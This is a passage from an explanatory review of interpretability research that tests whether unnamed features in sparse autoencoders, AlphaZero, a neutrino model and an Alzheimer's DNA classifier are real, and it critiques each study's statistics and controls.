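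Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar comparison on GPT-2. Latents from a random version of the network could still get high description scores, but few of them recurred across seeds, whereas many from the trained network did. Seed stability therefore showed a difference that the descriptions did not, without using any human concepts.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, partly answers Heap and colleagues. It compares dictionaries learned from two versions of the billion-weight Pythia model, one trained and one with random weights. Description scores were only slightly higher for the trained version, but most of the tests that use labelled concepts clearly separated the two.

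One of these tests checks whether a single latent, or a few, can identify a labelled property of a text, such as its language or topic. Another starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading shortcut, such as using gender to tell professors from nurses after training on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The researchers remove the latents most closely linked to gender and see whether the classifier gets better at recognizing the professions in a balanced set. In a third test, the random network scored higher, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that this score isn't comparable between networks.

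Their results show that the better tests can distinguish a trained network from a random one, but some of the difference comes from the networks themselves. A classifier that used all the activity, without a sparse autoencoder, was right 94% of the time on the trained network and 84% on the random one. The tests also need labelled concepts, so they can't check an unnamed feature.

### Dictionaries with random parts

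Even if the network has learned something, the sparse autoencoder may not have found it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first ran a test on artificial data whose features they knew. They created 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, added about 20 together at a time, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the sums. When all the features were equally common, one kind recovered 99.9% of them. The others recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the best method recovered 43% and the rest 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features. Fairly good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features.

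Nobody knows the right features for real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues built partly random dictionaries as baselines. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In a third, the encoder weights stayed random. If the usual tests measure what a dictionary has learned, an ordinary dictionary should do much better than any of these.

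The results below are for sparse autoencoders with 73,728 latents, trained on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. The concept test uses the single best latent for each concept, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing test changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether related facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Finding a concept | Editing a fact |
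|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen dictionary also had an average description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. With a random encoder, about 30% of the latents still scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines match fully trained dictionaries, which have a real, though often small, advantage. They repeated the comparisons in another layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, using three seeds each time. The fully trained dictionaries reconstructed the model's activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons. They also scored significantly better at finding concepts in 21 of 30 and at editing facts in 20 of 30.

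The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to that value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of pointing exactly at a given feature, but it could still move a long way towards one, so the dictionary's good scores may partly reflect real learning.

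The fully frozen versions are better null models and are clearly worse at copying and at editing facts. But random directions scored 0.69 at finding concepts, close to the trained dictionary's 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Picking the best-matching latent afterwards has the same problem as picking the best of thousands of stock-return factors.

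Finding concepts was also one of the SAEBench tests that separated trained networks from random ones. The two results are compatible because all of Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries used the activity of a trained network. The test seems better at showing whether a network contains information about a concept than at showing whether a dictionary has learned a latent for it.

### What a readable description is worth

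A high description score is good evidence that a latent responds to something recognizable in the text, which is a limited form of tracking a cause. But latents from random networks can score just as well, so the score is not good evidence that the network learned the pattern or uses it.

The score can mislead even as a measure of when a latent is active. Paulo and Belrose, and Korznikov and colleagues, tested each description on equal numbers of passages that did and did not activate the latent, but most latents are rarely active in ordinary text. Suppose a latent is active in one passage out of 100, and its description gives the right answer for 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones, for a score of 0.90. In 1,000 passages, the description would pick out 9 of the 10 active ones but also 99 inactive ones, so the latent would be inactive in more than nine out of ten of the passages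 picked out.

A good description is useful evidence that a latent will recur. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main dictionary, a perfect description score was about 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones, so a perfect score multiplies the odds that a latent is stable rather than unstable by about 4.5. However, training a few more dictionaries would test recurrence directly.

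A low score is harder to interpret, since the latent may be noise or may follow a pattern that the describing model failed to detect. A quarter of the latents that Paulo and Belrose described scored below 0.62, although the model can recognize most of the concepts people use in text. In material that people do not understand, a low score would be much weaker evidence against a feature.

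## Chess concepts taught from AlphaZero to grandmasters

A chess program's features are harder to check than a language model's, because the best programs play far better than anyone who might describe those features. Chess is still a useful place to look for unnamed features, because a player can test an idea without naming it, by seeing whether it helps to find good moves. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero is a good candidate because it learned by playing against itself, without any human games.

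An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), reports that simple models could predict many human concepts from AlphaZero's activity. However, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) says that most of the factors the 2022 paper extracted from the later layers remain uninterpreted. In a different chess network, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones.

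In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's later layers for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), adds the raw scores.

### From a search tree to a direction

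AlphaZero chooses a move in two steps. A neural network takes in the position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then builds a tree of possible continuations by following the promising moves, the likely replies and so on.

From this tree, Schut and colleagues take the line that AlphaZero prefers and a worse line, and record the activity of one layer of the network at each position along both. They then look for a direction v that solves this problem:

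minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every step t up to T

Here z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the activity after t moves of the preferred line and the worse line, and T is the length of the lines. The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong on the preferred line as on the worse one at every step. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimizing it favours directions that involve few units.

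As printed, the constraints have a trivial solution in which every entry of v is zero. A usable version needs a margin, for example that the left side exceed the right by at least 1. Suppose a layer has only three units, with these activations:

| | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | 3, 4, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 0 |
| After two moves | 1, 5, 2 | 2, 3, 1 | −1, 2, 1 |

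The solution is v = (0, 0.5, 0), which gives a margin of exactly 1 at both steps. It uses only the second unit, the one clearly more active on the preferred line at each step.

Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality for concepts about things to avoid, such as losing a piece. They also compare the preferred line with several worse ones that branch off at different points, which adds constraints and makes accidental solutions less likely.

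The layers they searched have 16,384 units, so some direction will almost always satisfy a few dozen constraints, whether or not the lines illustrate any concept. The direction is only interesting if it also applies to other positions. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on pairs of better and worse lines from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero. A simple classifier that used its latents to tell better lines from worse ones had an F-score of 0.58, compared with about 0.50 for guessing on balanced data. Good lines may therefore have little in common overall, though a narrower concept could still apply to some of them.

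### Two filters in place of a label

Schut and colleagues had no labels for new concepts, so they asked whether each direction was teachable and whether it was novel. (They had first run a known-answer test of the method on concepts with human labels.)

To test teachability, they collected a concept's prototypes, which are positions where the same v satisfies the constraints. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then measured how often the two chose the same move in the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

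The students that trained on prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. This is good evidence that the examples contain something a network can learn and apply to new positions. But these students also did better on random positions, so part of what they learned was probably general chess skill. The teaching was also made easier by the student having the same design as its teacher and sharing its early training.

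The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues fed 17,184 positions through the network and counted how many independent directions the resulting activity occupied, a number called its rank:

| | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the network | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
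| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in these two layers because positions from AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity there than positions from human games did, even though the raw positions were no more varied.

They then tried to rebuild each v from the main directions in each set of games. The novelty score is the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's. Suppose v has length 1 and each set supplies one direction. The human direction has a cosine of 0.3 with v, and AlphaZero's has a cosine of 0.5. The squared errors are 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 and 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so the score is 0.16. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions they used.

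Any positive score counts, so it would help to know how many random directions pass the same test. The filter also measures novelty relative to the games people have played, which are an incomplete record of what they know, since a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in games.

The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000.

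### The grandmasters' scores

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts, with no overlap between players. They first solved four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but without a description of the concept or any indication of which puzzles belonged together. Finally, they solved about four new puzzles per concept.

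| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the last score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. Both versions also put the number of puzzles per player at 36 to 48, but this counts the first set twice, because the players studied the puzzles they had already tried. Three of them saw 24 different puzzles, and the fourth saw about 31.

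Every score rose, and Hewitt and colleagues took this to show that the concepts were "alien, but learnable", but the samples are too small for such a definite conclusion. Together, the players went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. If their ability had not changed and the puzzles were independent, a difference that large would occur about 2% of the time. But much of the improvement came from the first grandmaster. The other three went from 13 out of 40 to 19 out of 39, a change that would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

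Schut and colleagues also report that players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, but the standard error looks wrong. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Whole-number changes that fit those counts and average 0.85 must have a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, which is still statistically significant but much weaker evidence of improvement.

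### A concept that one player learned

One grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for a concept and two of the four new ones. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece towards the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

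In another puzzle for the concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed this too and, after studying the line, called the pawn move "not natural".

Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to gain a long-term advantage, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. That could describe a lot of good chess, and they acknowledge that it isn't immediately clear exactly what the examples have in common. They also fitted a graph relating the concept to human-labelled ones, which linked it to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links partly clarify the concept, but they don't explain when a player should choose the bishop move.

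Going from none to two is also weak evidence of learning. Suppose a player learns nothing and has a 25% chance of solving any puzzle, which was the average before studying. The chance of scoring zero out of four and then at least two out of four is 0.32 × 0.26, or about 8%. Across 13 concepts, luck alone would produce about one such result on average.

### A concept that one player did not learn

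The preprint also discusses a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. Its examples involve the pawn moves g4 and a4. These moves are on opposite sides of the board, so the grandmaster would have had to work out the connection between them from the positions alone.

Several things could have caused the failure, and the score alone is not enough to tell which did. The direction might combine unrelated positions, leaving nothing to learn. The concept might be sound but need more than four examples, or the new puzzles might have been harder than the first ones. Schut and colleagues also mention overthinking.

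### Practice, priming and the missing control group

No control group took the two tests without studying the concepts in between, so some of the gain could come from practice. Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles to the two tests at random, so neither should be systematically easier. But with only four puzzles per concept in each test, a single easy one can raise a concept's score by 25 percentage points.

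The researchers also acknowledge that the study phase may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with players this strong, who already look for unusual ideas all the time. That is reasonable, but strong players can also quickly learn what kind of answer a test rewards. A player who noticed that AlphaZero usually avoided the natural move could improve without learning any of the concepts.

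A better control group would study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues used this control with the student networks, and using it with people would separate learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used a similar design to teach simple chess tactics to paid online workers. Everyone practised on the same puzzles and could receive recommended moves, but one group got no explanations, another got useful ones, and a third got empty ones such as "This move is the most advantageous."

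Near misses would also help. Press and Golubev asked language models to explain why one chess move is better than another by writing a rule that a computer can check. One rule, that Black has a pawn on d6, correctly separated positions that followed the better move from those that followed the worse one. But it also held in a position where White had started with the better move and then lost the advantage, so it did not explain the advantage. For the grandmasters, a near miss would be a position that resembles a concept's examples but where the natural move is best. Players who had only learned to prefer strange moves would get it wrong.

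The scoring is also a problem because only AlphaZero's move counts as correct. A grandmaster would get no credit for an equally good alternative, but full credit for choosing AlphaZero's move for a bad reason. An independent chess engine could instead measure how much each move improved or worsened the position. If the grandmasters' moves got better by that measure, they would have learned something about chess and not just how to match AlphaZero's moves.

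The players' comments that some of the ideas were "clever" and "something new" are encouraging, but they cannot replace such a measure because experts often disagree about what explains a position. When two titled players in Press and Golubev's study compared the same pair of explanations, they preferred the same one only 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### What teaching can establish

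With a proper control group and independent scoring, successful teaching would be strong evidence that a concept's examples share a real and useful pattern, even if nobody had named it. This would support the claim that the feature tracks a cause, which in chess means a property of the position that makes certain moves good.

A player's improvement after studying a concept's examples would not show that the player and the network had learned the same thing, since several patterns can fit a handful of examples. It would also be weak evidence that AlphaZero uses the direction v to choose its moves. The preprint tests this by strengthening a concept in the network's activity, but only for concepts with human labels. A more direct test would be to remove a new concept's direction (ablation) and check whether AlphaZero still finds the moves. To check whether the concept is reproducible, researchers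 could train AlphaZero again from another seed and look for a direction that picks out the same positions.

A failure to teach is much harder to interpret, because it can come from the pupil, the examples or the time available. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the strategy was certainly real. The researchers had 1,155 people play a game in which the best strategy is to accept early losses to reach larger rewards later. They randomly assigned the players to 30 groups of five generations each, and each generation after the first could learn from the one before. In half of the groups, the first generation included three machine players that had discovered the strategy.

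Only one of 600 people in the groups without machines discovered the strategy, so practice alone cannot explain why it was common in the groups with machines. People in all 15 of those groups learned it at first. Every later generation learned it too in nine of them, but it died out in the other six, although it would have earned those players just as many points.

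## An unnamed direction in a neutrino model

Grandmasters could try out AlphaZero's concepts because people play chess too. Nobody can read a neutrino detector with comparable skill, but physicists can simulate its signals and know what produced each simulated one. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Raphaël Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues used simulated signals to study PolarBERT, a network that estimates a neutrino's direction of travel. They found a feature that physicists can name, but the network's estimate hardly depends on it. The estimate is most sensitive to a direction in the network's activity that matches nothing they tested. They call this direction an axis to avoid confusion with the neutrino's direction.

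### What PolarBERT learns

The IceCube detector consists of 5,160 light sensors spread through a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole. When a neutrino hits an atom, it can produce charged particles that give off light as they travel through the ice. The sensors record each light pulse's arrival time and its size, which physicists call its charge. Some pulses are flagged "auxiliary", which means they are less reliable and more likely to be noise. An event is the set of pulses recorded together.

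*PolarBERT* (Timiryasov, Tastet and Ruchayskiy, 2024) describes a network first trained without labels. The talk *PolarBERT, a foundation model for the IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (2025) gives the details. The network receives up to 127 pulses from an event, with the identity of some sensors hidden, and learns to predict those identities. It must also predict the event's total charge from a summary, a single list of numbers. For large events, it can't just add up the charges, because it sees only a sample of the pulses.

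They then added a direction head, a small network that turns the summary into a direction, and trained the whole model on simulated events with known directions. Its average error was about 56°, compared with 90° for random guessing. That would have earned a silver medal in a public competition on the same data.

### From a candidate to a causal feature

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 latents on the 256-number summary. They looked for latents that track known properties of an event, such as its brightness or its share of auxiliary pulses. They chose candidates using 69,632 events, tested them on another 59,648, and kept a third set for experiments on the network.

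A candidate latent had to separate two kinds of event with a score of at least 0.75. The score is the probability that the latent is more active on a random event of the first kind than on a random event of the second, so guessing gives 0.5. One latent scored 0.91 at separating bright events with few auxiliary pulses from dim events dominated by them, and it did equally well on the second set.

The next step, nuisance matching, checks whether a latent tracks the property itself or something correlated with it. Suppose a latent responds only to total light. Clean events tend to be brighter, so it would separate clean events from noisy ones fairly well. The latent's score should fall to about 0.5 if the researchers compare each clean event only with noisy events of the same brightness. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues matched events on total charge, the number of pulses, the number of non-auxiliary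 pulses and the two angles that give the neutrino's true direction. The bright-clean latent still scored 0.79, so they labeled it "validated".

Matching removed some promising candidates. Among the events that activated one rejected latent most strongly, clean events were about 15 times as common as usual, the same as for the bright-clean latent. But the rejected latent's overall score was only 0.60, and it fell to 0.51 after matching. Anyone who named latents from their strongest examples would probably have given both the same name.

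The final step tests whether the network uses the latent. The researchers ablated it and measured how much the direction head's error grew. Removing almost any latent damages the summary a little, so they also removed 20 other latents that were active about equally often, as controls. They called a latent "causal" only if removing it increased the error on events with the property by at least 0.05° and by clearly more than removing the controls did, and if the increase was concentrated on those events. They fixed these thresholds in advance.

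Even so, one latent passed by a small margin in one dictionary because its controls happened to vary little. Its counterparts in three other dictionaries, trained from different seeds, failed.

### A feature that one output uses and another does not

Removing the bright-clean latent increased the direction error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for the controls. Replacing the whole summary with its average moved the predicted direction by 56.4°, so 0.034° is negligible. Removing the corresponding latents in the other dictionaries changed the error by at most about 0.1°.

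Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also removed 194 latents that were less active on events with more auxiliary pulses, in case these latents carried the same information. The error still barely changed. They then replaced the bright-clean feature's activity on noisy events with its activity on clean ones, which also had no effect. These results are good evidence that the direction head doesn't use the feature.

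They next trained a second small network, an uncertainty head, on the same summary to predict the size of the direction error, without changing the rest of PolarBERT. When they removed the bright-clean latent, the predicted error rose by about 36% (measured on the error plus one degree), so a prediction of 20° would become about 28°. The latent's counterparts passed the same test in all four dictionaries.

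This makes physical sense, since a bright, clean event should be easier to reconstruct. The uncertainty head is also useful on new events. The median direction error was 51.3° for all events, 20.2° for the fifth with the most charge, and 3.15° for the fifth with the smallest predicted error.

Whether a network uses a feature therefore depends on which output one examines, and an unnamed feature that fails an ablation test on one output could still matter to another. The bright-clean feature may be in the summary because the first stage of training required the network to predict total charge. A linear formula could recover 99.7% of the variation in total charge from the summary before the direction training and 96.0% afterwards, even though the direction training did not require the network to keep this information.

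Another latent had a large effect on the direction estimate but was harder to interpret. Removing it increased the error by 15.0° on bright clean events and 10.9° on dim ones. Its average activity rose steadily with total charge, a measure of brightness, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across groups of events, but the correlation across individual events was only 0.05. Both raising and lowering its activity made the direction estimate worse. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues concluded that the latent helps to keep the summary in its normal range, and did not name it after brightness.

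### How the Jacobian finds an axis

The direction head depends on the summary, but hardly at all on the features anyone could name. To find out what it does depend on, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues measured how its output changes when each number in the summary changes slightly. The summary has 256 numbers and the head outputs three, which give a direction in space, so the rates of change for each event i form a 3 × 256 table called the Jacobian, Jᵢ. Moving the summary a small distance ε along a unit vector v changes the output by about εJᵢv. The length of Jᵢv is the head's sensitivity along v for that event.

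They then combined 8,000 events:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀJᵢ

For any axis v, vᵀMv is the head's average squared sensitivity along it. The first eigenvector of M is the axis where this average is largest. Its share of the total is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The calculation resembles PCA, except that it finds the direction in which the output is most sensitive rather than the one in which the activity varies most.

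This is an established method for studying complicated simulations. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (Constantine and Gleich, 2014) uses it to find combinations of inputs that, on average, change a result more than others do. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) cautions that not every function has a small set of such combinations.

The average can be misleading because squaring gives large sensitivities extra weight. Suppose a summary has two numbers, a and b, and there are ten events. In one event, the output moves by 10° per unit of a and doesn't respond to b. In the other nine, it moves by 1° per unit of b and doesn't respond to a. The average squared sensitivity is 100/10 = 10 for a and 9/10 = 0.9 for b. The method would choose a, with a share of 10/10.9, or 92%, although a has no effect in nine of the ten events.

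### Evidence that the axis is real

For the direction head, the leading axis accounted for 98% of the total squared sensitivity. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues calculated this axis separately on two sets of events and got results 5.6° apart. Two random axes in 256 dimensions would be almost at right angles, so the agreement can't be due to chance in the choice of events or to a single extreme event. Both sets went through the same trained head, though, so the agreement does not show that another head would have the same axis.

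They also trained other dictionaries by rewarding them for preserving the direction head's output. Two of these also had to reconstruct the summary, and each had six latents whose removal clearly affected the predicted direction. For one of the two, the paper reports a cosine of about 0.8 between this set of latents and the sensitive part of the summary. By chance, the closest mixture of six unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given axis.

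This supports the finding because the two methods work differently, but the support isn't fully independent. Both methods search for whatever changes the output of the same head, so we should expect some agreement. The alignment also involves a set of latents, so it's unclear whether any one of them points along the axis.

Moving the summary along the sensitive directions changed the predicted direction, and the change differed from event to event. This is weak evidence by itself, because the method selected those directions for their effect on the output. The paper doesn't report the size of the effect or compare it with the effect of moving along other directions.

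None of the validated latents had a cosine above 0.15 with the axis. The researchers fitted linear formulas that predict five quantities from the summary: direction error, total charge, two measures of auxiliary activity, and the neutrino's vertical angle. The weights of these formulas also aligned only weakly with the axis. The researchers did not fit a formula for the horizontal angle, an obvious candidate for a network that predicts directions, although they did test the other dictionaries' latents against it.

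A low cosine is also weaker evidence than it seems. If two numbers in the summary have a correlation of 0.9, an event that is high on one will usually be high on the other, even though their axes have a cosine of zero. Activity along the unnamed axis could therefore follow total charge quite closely even if the axis has a low cosine with the direction for charge. To check this, one could calculate each event's position on the axis and correlate it with the event's known properties.

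### Evidence that it is not one shared feature

The axis captures almost none of the head's sensitivity in a typical event. The median share is 0%, while a random axis would capture 1/256, or 0.4%, on average. The mean share is 14.9%, because the axis captures a large share in a minority of events. Given that mean, the axis can account for half or more of the sensitivity in at most about 30% of events.

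The uncertainty head shows what a widely shared axis looks like:

| | Direction head | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the axes from two sets of events | 5.6° | 0.4° |
| Share of total squared sensitivity | 98% | 78% |
| Median share within a single event | 0% | 77% |
| Quantity that the axis matches best | None of those tested | Direction error |

The direction head's axis looks more important than the uncertainty head's when judged by its share of total sensitivity, but much less important when judged by single events. A few very sensitive events can account for nearly all of the total, as in the example with ten events.

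The axis also overlaps with the directions in which the summary varies most. Its cosines with the first two principal components are 0.62 and 0.52. Because these components are at right angles to each other, together they contain 0.62² + 0.52² = 0.65 of the axis's squared length. The cosine between the axis and the plane they span is therefore 0.81, about the same as the axis's alignment with the specially trained latents. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues describe the axis as related to these components but clearly distinct, which is true of each component separately, but the axis may be largely a mixture of the two. PCA would not have revealed which mixture the head uses.

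Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues call the axis a summary of where sensitivity concentrates across the data set, and say it is not a bottleneck through which every prediction passes. An earlier conference abstract from August 2026, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Bonnet-Guerrini's *Sparse autoencoders for a neutrino foundation model*, made the stronger claim that the direction head was "relying instead on a single axis". The numbers support the later, more careful description.

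The direction head's design could also have produced the axis. Networks that predict directions often calculate a raw arrow and then scale it to length 1. If this head does so, a small sideways push turns a raw arrow of length 0.01 100 times as far as one of length 1. Because the method squares sensitivities, the event with the shorter arrow counts 10,000 times as much. The axis would then mostly describe events for which the head had almost no preferred direction. Such events might well have similar summaries, and if so, the axis would recur in any large sample.

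However, the Jacobian could also understate how much the head uses the axis, because it measures only the effect of very small changes. A larger movement along the axis might change the head's answer even if a slight one does not. This is plausible here because in most events the head barely responds to small changes, but replacing the whole summary with the average moves its answer by 56.4°.

On this evidence, the axis probably summarizes a minority of unusually sensitive events. It is too stable to be sampling noise, but there is little reason to call it a single feature that the model generally uses to predict direction. The sensitive events could still share a real feature that nobody has named.

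### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A good test would use larger changes and keep them realistic. Take a new event with summary h and another event, chosen at random, with summary h′. Then replace only the first event's position along the axis:

h_new = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

The direction head's output for h_new shows how much the axis matters in that event. The researchers would repeat the swap for thousands of events and compare the results with those from swaps along control axes. The summary should vary as much across events along each control axis as it does along v. A swap along a random axis would usually change the summary much less, which would make v look unusually important. Mixtures of the leading principal components would be suitable controls if they were chosen to be at right angles to v.

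| If the axis is | Swapping positions along it should |
|---|---|
| One feature that most predictions use | Change most predictions much more than the control swaps do |
| One feature that matters only in some events | Have a large effect in one group of similar events and little elsewhere |
| A summary of several features | Affect several groups, each of which responds more strongly to an axis of its own |
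| An artefact of averaging | Change predictions no more than the control swaps do |

The second and third results would require finding the groups without using the swaps. One way is to divide each event's squared sensitivities by their total, so that every event counts equally, and then cluster events by the axes they are most sensitive to. The researchers would have to leave out events with almost no sensitivity, because their axes would mostly reflect rounding error. To test the short-arrow explanation, the researchers could repeat the Jacobian calculation on the head's raw output. If the axis disappears, the scaling produced it.

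They could also train several new direction heads from different seeds on the same frozen summary. The heads' axes would be directly comparable because the 256 numbers would mean the same thing in each. If every head had nearly the same axis, that axis would be hard to dismiss as a quirk of one training run.

Finding what the axis tracks would take a different experiment, which is fairly easy to run in simulation. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues have already altered events to test the latents they named. For instance, they added artificial auxiliary pulses, and the bright-clean latent's activity fell, as expected. Physicists could likewise simulate the same neutrino again, changing its energy, starting point or direction one at a time, and record how far the event moves along the unnamed axis. This would show which changes move the event along the axis, even if no one can name it.

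## Blood-DNA features in a model that detects Alzheimer's disease

Physicists can rerun a simulated neutrino event with one thing changed, but doctors can't do that with a patient, so it is harder to find out what a medical network's features track. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) examines a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA in blood. Goodfire, which studies the inside of neural networks, did the work with Prima Mente, the company that built this one. The features that mattered most tracked the length of DNA fragments. Biologists have measured fragment length for years, so these features were easy to name, but few people had connected it with Alzheimer's, and it is still unclear whether the disease changes fragment length.

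### From DNA fragments to nine latents

Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where it circulates as short fragments called cell-free DNA. In cells, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, and enzymes tend to cut the DNA between spools. Many fragments are therefore about 167 base pairs long, enough to wrap around one spool and include a short stretch of the DNA between spools. Some bases carry a chemical tag called a methyl group, and the pattern of these tags, or methylation, differs between cell types.

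Prima Mente's network, Pleiades, has 7 billion weights and learned from 1.9 trillion tokens, each standing for a DNA base or a methyl group. To detect Alzheimer's, a second network combines Pleiades' activity on all the DNA fragments from each region of the genome, then combines the regions into a summary of the person. Prima Mente trained this second network on blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex.

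The researchers first tested which properties of a fragment a simple model could predict from Pleiades' last layer. The simple model predicted length and methylation accurately, and genomic position less well. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and used gradient attribution to estimate how much each latent contributes to an output, based on how fast the output changes with the latent's activity. Nine latents accounted for most of the classification, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

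This is reasonable evidence that the classifier uses fragment length. But gradients describe only the effects of small changes, so ablating the nine latents would be a more direct check. A latent that correlates with length could instead encode something that varies with it, such as the type of cell a fragment came from. Comparing fragments of equal length from different cell types would test this, much as the neutrino researchers compared events of equal brightness.

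Goodfire also plotted the fragments on three principal components and found that they formed a U, ordered by length. The U is weak evidence that length has a special role, because PCA tends to produce such curves from any data that vary smoothly. A bend at a biologically important length would be more interesting, but Goodfire describes the curvature at 167 base pairs as a minimum in one part of the study and a peak in another.

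### Eleven measurements in place of a network

The researchers next tried to replace the network with a simple classifier, a step they call distillation. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments too short to wrap around a nucleosome, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. They then replaced each value with its rank among the same person's 354 regions to reduce differences between batches of samples.

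They then drew 100 random resamples of the training group and kept the candidates that were selected in at least 90 of them. This left eleven, which a logistic regression combined into a score with one weight for each.

Surviving the resamples is limited evidence that the eleven features are related to Alzheimer's disease, because every resample reuses the same 81 people. If none of the 2,478 candidates were related to the disease, about 124 would still pass the usual 5% test by chance, and the strongest of these would probably survive most resamples too. The eleven need to be tested on new people to find out whether they were also chance results.

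Distillation makes the finding much easier to test, because anyone with suitable sequencing data can calculate eleven numbers without Pleiades. But the simple classifier's success doesn't prove that Pleiades works the same way. The researchers chose their measures partly because earlier work had linked short fragments to disease, and many other measures of length might have done equally well. Comparing the two classifiers' scores for each person would show how closely they agree.

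### What 25 people can show

The independent test used 25 people from another cohort, called OPTIMA, who differed from the Oxford group mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. Blood collection and sequencing may also have differed. Goodfire built classifiers from two other kinds of measurement in the same way, for comparison:

| Classifier | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
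| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated mixture of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three combined | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| Final classifier, on a Parkinson's data set | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.62 |

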